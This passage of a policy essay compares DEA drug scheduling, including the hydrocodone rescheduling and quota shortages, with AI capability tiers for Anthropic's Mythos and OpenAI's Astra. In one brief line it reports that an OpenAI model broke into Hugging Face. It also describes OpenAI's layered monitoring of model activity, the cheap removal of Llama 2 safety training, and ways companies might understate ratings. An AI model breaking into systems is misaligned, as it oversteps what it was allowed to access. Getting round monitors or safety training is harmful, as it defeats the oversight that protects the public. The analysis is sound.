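Gatekeepers may prefer large institutions because they are easier to check. When Anthropic first gave outsiders access to a Mythos model, in April 2026, its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Starting with these companies was sensible because they protect many people. The Linux Foundation was also a partner, and Anthropic gave access to dozens of other organisations that maintain important software. But a volunteer who maintains a small program used in thousands of products may have no security department to fill in the application, even though attackers could find that program just as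 useful.

Marijuana businesses face a similar problem. Some states have let people with criminal records run licensed shops, to make up for some of the harm of past drug enforcement. ABC News reports that nobody yet knows whether the DEA will accept those owners. If it applies its usual checks, federal registration could favour larger companies with clean records and good lawyers.

An AI company could reduce this bias by publishing its criteria and letting a trusted organisation vouch for individuals who have no employer in the field. An outside body could hear appeals, but it would have to keep the details of the company's checks confidential, since a criminal could use them to prepare a convincing application.

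### Public weights end the split

A company can't keep two levels of access to a model once anyone can download the weights. It can no longer monitor requests, close accounts or update the filters on copies that other people run. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. That model is old now, and developers may have since found safeguards that are harder to remove. Toh and Jain sensibly propose testing whether safeguards survive deliberate retraining before anyone publishes the weights.

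Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them. The thief can make any number of copies, and the company can't get them back, whereas someone who steals a bottle of Xyrem has only that bottle, which is gone once somebody drinks it.

Even if nobody steals Mythos or Astra, another developer may publish a model with the same abilities. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed one on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, so if that cybersecurity gap stays the same, people may be able to download a model with similar hacking abilities by about April 2027. It could take longer, because benchmarks can miss differences that matter in a real attack.

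The restrictions on Astra and Mythos are therefore mainly a head start for defenders. Six months is enough to repair many flaws, but only if the people who maintain the software get access early. Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers will publish powerful models regardless, and that their scheme would only make this rarer. They also recognise that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and inspect them independently. A downloadable model would also help the volunteer whom Anthropic had turned away, but criminals would get it on the same day.

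## What a tier triggers, and how that shapes the dispute

Companies and patients care whether a product is in Schedule I or Schedule III because the schedule affects many other rules, including those on refills, prison sentences and taxes. People who argue about a drug's pharmacology often have one of these effects in mind. AI tiers have consequences too. In August 2026, the possibility of a Critical rating helped stop some of OpenAI's training for two weeks.

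### What each schedule sets off

| Effect | Schedule I | Schedule II | Schedules III to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Separate DEA registration, with a review of each study | Simpler registration | Simpler registration |
| Prescriptions | None | No refills | Up to five refills in six months for III and IV |
| Production quotas | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Longest prison term for a basic first trafficking offence | 20 years | 20 years | 10 years for III, 5 for IV, 1 for V |
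| Normal tax deductions for businesses that break federal drug law | No | No | Yes |

A drug can leave Schedule I only if it is found to have an accepted medical use, but several of the biggest effects of scheduling change only between Schedules II and III. If DEA had moved marijuana to Schedule II, as two governors asked in 2011, doctors could have prescribed an approved version, but marijuana shops would have paid the same tax as before.

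The tax rule, section 280E of the tax code, dates from 1982. The year before, a Minneapolis drug dealer persuaded the Tax Court to let him deduct his business expenses, including a scale and part of his rent. Congress responded by denying deductions to anyone who traffics in Schedule I or II drugs. A state-licensed marijuana shop is a trafficker under federal law, so it can subtract what it paid for its stock but not what it spends on wages, rent or advertising.

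Suppose a shop sells $1 million of marijuana that cost it $600,000, and spends another $300,000 on staff and premises. Its profit is $100,000, and at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent it would normally owe $21,000. Under section 280E it pays tax on $400,000 and owes $84,000, which is most of its profit.

None of the findings DEA must make concerns tax, so a shop owner who wants the deductions has to argue that marijuana has a medical use and less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II. Opponents have practical concerns too. Smart Approaches to Marijuana objects to giving the industry a tax break. A move to Schedule III also threatens part of the business of the drug-testing companies whose trade association joined the 2026 hearing, because a 1986 executive order on drug tests for federal employees defines illegal drugs as those in Schedules I and II.

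A party with money at stake can still be right about the pharmacology. But better science is unlikely to end a dispute when each party would want its preferred outcome whatever the studies found. Some people may also be seeking rescheduling for an effect it wouldn't have. Federal law bases the heaviest marijuana sentences on the weight of marijuana involved, not its schedule, so rescheduling would leave those sentences unchanged.

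### Hydrocodone moves to Schedule II

The best evidence on what a schedule does comes from hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller. Hydrocodone on its own was already in Schedule II, but until 2014, tablets that combined it with a milder painkiller such as acetaminophen were in Schedule III. These combination products made up 46 percent of American opioid sales. On October 6, 2014, the DEA moved them to Schedule II, and doctors could no longer authorise refills.

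Christopher Jones, Peter Lurie and Douglas Throckmorton used a national database of pharmacy sales to compare the year before the change with the year after. The first column below shows this comparison, as reported in both Walley (2016), *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*, and The Hospitalist. Prescribing had already been falling slowly, so the researchers also estimated how far it fell below that trend. Lurie gave those estimates in an interview with FDA.

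| | Plain comparison | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone combination prescriptions | Down 22% (26.3 million) | Down 17% (21 million) |
| Hydrocodone combination tablets | Down 16% (1.1 billion) | Down 13% (905 million) |
| All opioid prescriptions | | Down 6% (14 million) |
| All opioid tablets | | Down 5% (750 million) |

The adjusted figures imply that other opioids replaced about a third of the lost prescriptions. All three researchers worked for the federal health department or the FDA, which had recommended the change, so they had some interest in its success. But their data contain a good sign that the rescheduling caused the decline. Refills, which Schedule II forbids, accounted for 74 percent of it. A general loss of enthusiasm for opioids would have reduced new prescriptions as well.

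Gupta and colleagues found more substitution when they looked for sudden breaks in prescribing among patients with commercial insurance or private Medicare plans. According to NBER's *Tighter Regulation Lowers Targeted, but Not Overall, Opioid Use* (2020), hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 13 percent, while prescriptions for tramadol, a less strictly controlled opioid, rose by 10 percent and those for other less regulated opioids by 28 percent. These increases offset the entire fall. Both studies found that the rule reduced use of the drug it targeted, but their results differ on whether it reduced opioid use overall. They covered different patients and measured the change differently, so neither result refutes the other.

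Doctors also adapted. Among 21,955 patients who had common operations at 75 Michigan hospitals, the first opioid prescription after surgery grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets. The share of patients who got a refill fell by about five percentage points, and the total amount patients received over 30 days did not change significantly. Surgeons probably gave patients more tablets to begin with because they could no longer authorise a refill by telephone. This pattern did not appear at every hospital. *Postoperative opioid prescribing practices and the impact of the hydrocodone schedule change* (2018) found that surgeons switched from hydrocodone to oxycodone and tramadol, but that the average dose stayed the same for most operations.

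### Did buyers go online?

In *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) looked for customers who had switched from pharmacies to illegal sellers. They collected data from 31 cryptomarkets, which are hidden websites where people buy drugs with currencies such as Bitcoin. The sites don't publish sales figures, so the researchers counted customer reviews.

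By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales by American sellers on these sites. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 6.7 percent without the schedule change. They found no similar rise for sedatives, stimulants or steroids, or for prescription opioids from sellers in other countries. Fentanyl went from the least popular of four prescription opioids to the second most popular.

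Like the Michigan figures, this estimate comes from an interrupted time series. The researchers fit a trend to the period before a change, extend it past the change, and compare it with what happened. The method accounts for existing trends but not for other changes at about the same time. The comparison groups help, because a general boom in online drug buying should have raised sales of sedatives and stimulants too.

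They can't rule out a cause that affected only American opioids. One candidate is illegal fentanyl, which was spreading through the United States during those years. Another is DEA's decision to schedule tramadol for the first time, seven weeks before it moved hydrocodone. Martin and colleagues included tramadol in their opioid counts, so their data can't separate the effects of the two decisions.

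The trend before the change was also uncertain, so the 6.7 percent figure has a plausible range of 3.7 to 9.6 percent. The schedule change may well have sent some buyers to illegal sellers, but the researchers measured shares of sales rather than numbers of pills, so the study doesn't show how many buyers switched or how many of the missing 905 million tablets people replaced online.

Hospital records are a little more worrying. *Opioid Prescriptions in Older Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018) found that opioid use fell modestly after the change, with no significant difference in opioid-related hospital admissions overall. But the odds of an opioid-related admission without a recorded opioid prescription rose by 24 percent. Illegal use could explain this, but so could patients taking leftover pills from an old prescription.

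The measured effect of rescheduling hydrocodone can depend heavily on which patients researchers study. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* found that hydrocodone use among older women with early breast cancer fell from about 55 percent to nearly 40 percent, while use of other opioids rose. Among people dying of lung cancer, *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found no significant immediate change, only a steady decline throughout the study. A researcher who simply compared the lung cancer patients before and after rescheduling would have attributed the
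decline to the schedule, when it probably had several causes, including national prescribing guidelines in 2016.

The rescheduling clearly reduced refills. It is much less clear whether it achieved its purpose of reducing addiction or overdoses. Lurie acknowledged that the study could not show this, or whether patients in pain had lost a drug they needed.

### Quotas and medicine shortages

DEA sets a yearly national ceiling on production of each Schedule I or II substance. It then gives each manufacturer its own quota, as FDLI's *The DEA Quota System* explains. A factory that turns the raw drug into tablets also needs a quota to buy it. Since 2023, DEA has divided both kinds of quota into smaller ones for specific purposes, according to Brookings' *Bound by quota*.

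GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015) counted 168 shortages of controlled medicines between January 2001 and June 2013, which lasted nearly a year on average. DEA missed its own deadline for proposing the national ceilings every year from 2001 to 2014, by about five months on average. Manufacturers often learned their limits in late December and had to start production in January. When a company asked for more during the year, DEA took an average of 58 days to answer.

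Manufacturers blamed quotas for only seven of the 40 shortages of Schedule II drugs that began between 2010 and mid-2013. They attributed the other 33 to problems such as factory delays and poor quality. Even those seven claims are questionable, since a company that wants a bigger quota has a reason to blame DEA. DEA denied that quotas could cause a shortage. It argued that if it lets a company use 10,000 grams of morphine, the company decides how much goes into tablets and how much into injections. GAO replied that a company can't make that decision until DEA allows it the morphine.

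GAO could not settle the question, partly because an estimated 44 percent of DEA's quota records for 2011 contained errors. After DEA objected to the draft report, GAO changed the title to put less emphasis on a link between quotas and shortages.

Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (2026) argues that quotas contribute to shortages mainly by prolonging them. Injectable morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl have been in shortage since 2017, but injections use less than 5 percent of each substance's quota, so the national ceiling can't be the problem. But if contamination closes one factory, its unused quota stays there until the owner gives it up. A competitor may be unable to make up the lost supply because DEA limits each company's stock based on that company's recent sales.

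Brookings thinks the ceiling itself is too low for the stimulants that treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), because DEA estimates need from past sales. Suppose patients need 120 units, but the ceiling is 100 and late quotas limit sales to 95. If DEA starts from 95 the next year, it would be treating the shortage as evidence that patients need less. Brookings' *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* calls this a ratchet.

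The case for quotas is that making fewer pills leaves fewer to divert. During the opioid epidemic, DEA's critics complained that it had let manufacturers make far too many. The Press Herald reported that Patrick Morrisey, then West Virginia's attorney general, called the quota system a "colossal failure in the enforcement of our drug system". On this view, DEA should have set stricter quotas.

Brookings answers that diversion happens later, in prescribing and at pharmacies, and that a production limit can't cut supply to corrupt clinics without also cutting it to cancer wards. A 2018 law has this problem because it requires DEA to estimate the diversion of five opioids and subtract it from the quota. If patients need 100 tonnes and criminals divert two, DEA lowers the quota to 98. Unless the criminals stop, they still take two, and patients get 96.

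Both complaints can be right. A very loose quota allows the sort of oversupply Morrisey objected to, while a very tight one hurts patients before it hurts dealers, who have other sources. Quotas seem useful as a crude upper limit but poor at controlling diversion within it. Brookings wants Congress to give the job to FDA, because a police agency has more reason to worry about a diverted pill than about a patient who goes without.

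### What a possible Critical rating cost OpenAI

An AI company has the opposite problem, because it pays for its own safeguards while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. OpenAI described some of those costs on August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and the pause was its first for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

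The break-in at Hugging Face had happened a few weeks earlier, so not all of the burden came from the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to separate some of the rating's effects from those of the break-in.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's possible rating |
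| Largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | The same, until OpenAI had more evidence that its models behaved as intended |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools | Any model at least as capable as Sol |
| Monitoring of everything else Astra does with tools | Astra's possible rating |
| Strictest isolation from the internet and other systems | Work on Astra or on cybersecurity |

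Isolation delayed research because engineers had to move each project into a more secure environment before it could resume. Many projects were still waiting when OpenAI published the post.

The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, and would use far more if OpenAI's most powerful monitors read everything. Instead, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

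### The temptation to avoid a high tier

A company might reasonably compare the cost of safeguards with the harm they prevent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model will cause a disaster without them, and that they cost $100 million. The disaster would do $50 billion of damage, but the company would lose only $5 billion, in lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it saves money by leaving the safeguards out. Society's expected loss is $500 million, five times what the safeguards cost. (The numbers are invented, but the gap exists whenever other people would bear most of the harm.)

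The company can avoid this burden in three ways. It can rate the model too low, perhaps by choosing tests that are easy to pass or explaining away a bad result. It can redefine the tier so that the model no longer qualifies. Or it can keep the rating and weaken the duties that come with it.

OpenAI did none of these with Astra in August. It accepted burdensome restrictions while it was still unsure that the model was Critical. Anthropic had also accepted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 based on doubt alone. These decisions are good evidence that companies don't simply choose the least burdensome rating.

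But OpenAI made its decision just after one of its models had broken into another company, when rating a model too low would have been unusually embarrassing. A Critical rating is also publicity for a model's capabilities. And we see only the burdensome ratings that companies announce, not the ones they considered and rejected. A leading company can bear a two-week delay, so Astra doesn't show what a company would do if a rating stopped its work for a year while its competitors carried on.

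Anthropic's history suggests that a company facing that prospect would change the rule rather than falsify a rating. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause, which had never stopped any of its training. Six months later, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic maintained that its own safety measures prevented the behaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That may be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has no need to pause or is just unwilling to.

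Changing the rule is also safer for the company than giving a false rating, which could lead employees to complain publicly and, in California, could break the law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A new version of the policy is legal, and the company can defend it in public. The duties attached to a tier are therefore at least as important to watch as the ratings. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework while the restrictions on Astra were still in force, which looks suspicious, but it said the new approach would build on the old one and extend beyond it. The test will be whether the finished version would still have required OpenAI to do what it did in August.

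Governments could reduce the temptation by making companies liable for more of the harm, which would raise the $5 billion in the example. Cheaper safeguards would also help, because the same selfish company would pay for them if better monitors cut their cost from $100 million to $40 million.

### One bundle or separate safeguards

Drug law attaches a fixed bundle of duties to each schedule. To end refills for hydrocodone, DEA had to move the drug to Schedule II and accept every other rule that came with it. But Schedule II set no federal limit on the size of the first prescription, so surgeons in Michigan got around the ban on refills by writing larger ones. If DEA had been able to choose rules separately, it could have added such a limit and left out rules that did little good.

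Lawrence and Pozen make a broader version of this complaint in the *Science* article *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist*. They argue that the fixed set of schedules often forces regulators either to treat drug users as criminals or to let companies exploit them. No schedule lets a regulator make marijuana legal while restricting how companies profit from it. According to Marijuana Moment, they conclude that DEA can't reach a sensible outcome for marijuana however wisely it applies the law.

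AI companies have more freedom to match the safeguard to the risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs filters on biology questions, while one that can break into computers needs isolation during training. If a single high rating triggered both, the company would have to add some protection it didn't need, and rating a model honestly would become more burdensome.

A fixed bundle is easier to enforce, though. A pharmacist or inspector who sees "Schedule II" knows that refills aren't allowed. If an AI company chooses separate safeguards for every model, an outsider has to work out whether each choice was good enough. The company can also drop one expensive measure without changing the rating, and few people may notice.

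The best arrangement is probably a short, fixed list of requirements for every model in a high tier, plus separate safeguards. The list would require the company to arrange outside testing, protect the model strongly against theft and report serious incidents. For each separate safeguard, the company would publish which route to harm it blocks and what evidence would justify removing it. The fixed list should stay short because each item adds to the burden of a high rating, even when the model doesn't need it.

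Lawmakers should also be careful about attaching other consequences to a tier. Section 280E refers to Schedules I and II, so an order from the Attorney General can change a marijuana shop's tax bill without Congress voting on the tax. The Attorney General is a public official who must follow a legal procedure, but if a law on insurance or government contracts applied to any model that its developer rates "Critical", OpenAI could change who has to obey it by editing its own framework. Such a law should describe the dangerous ability instead of referring to the developer's rating.
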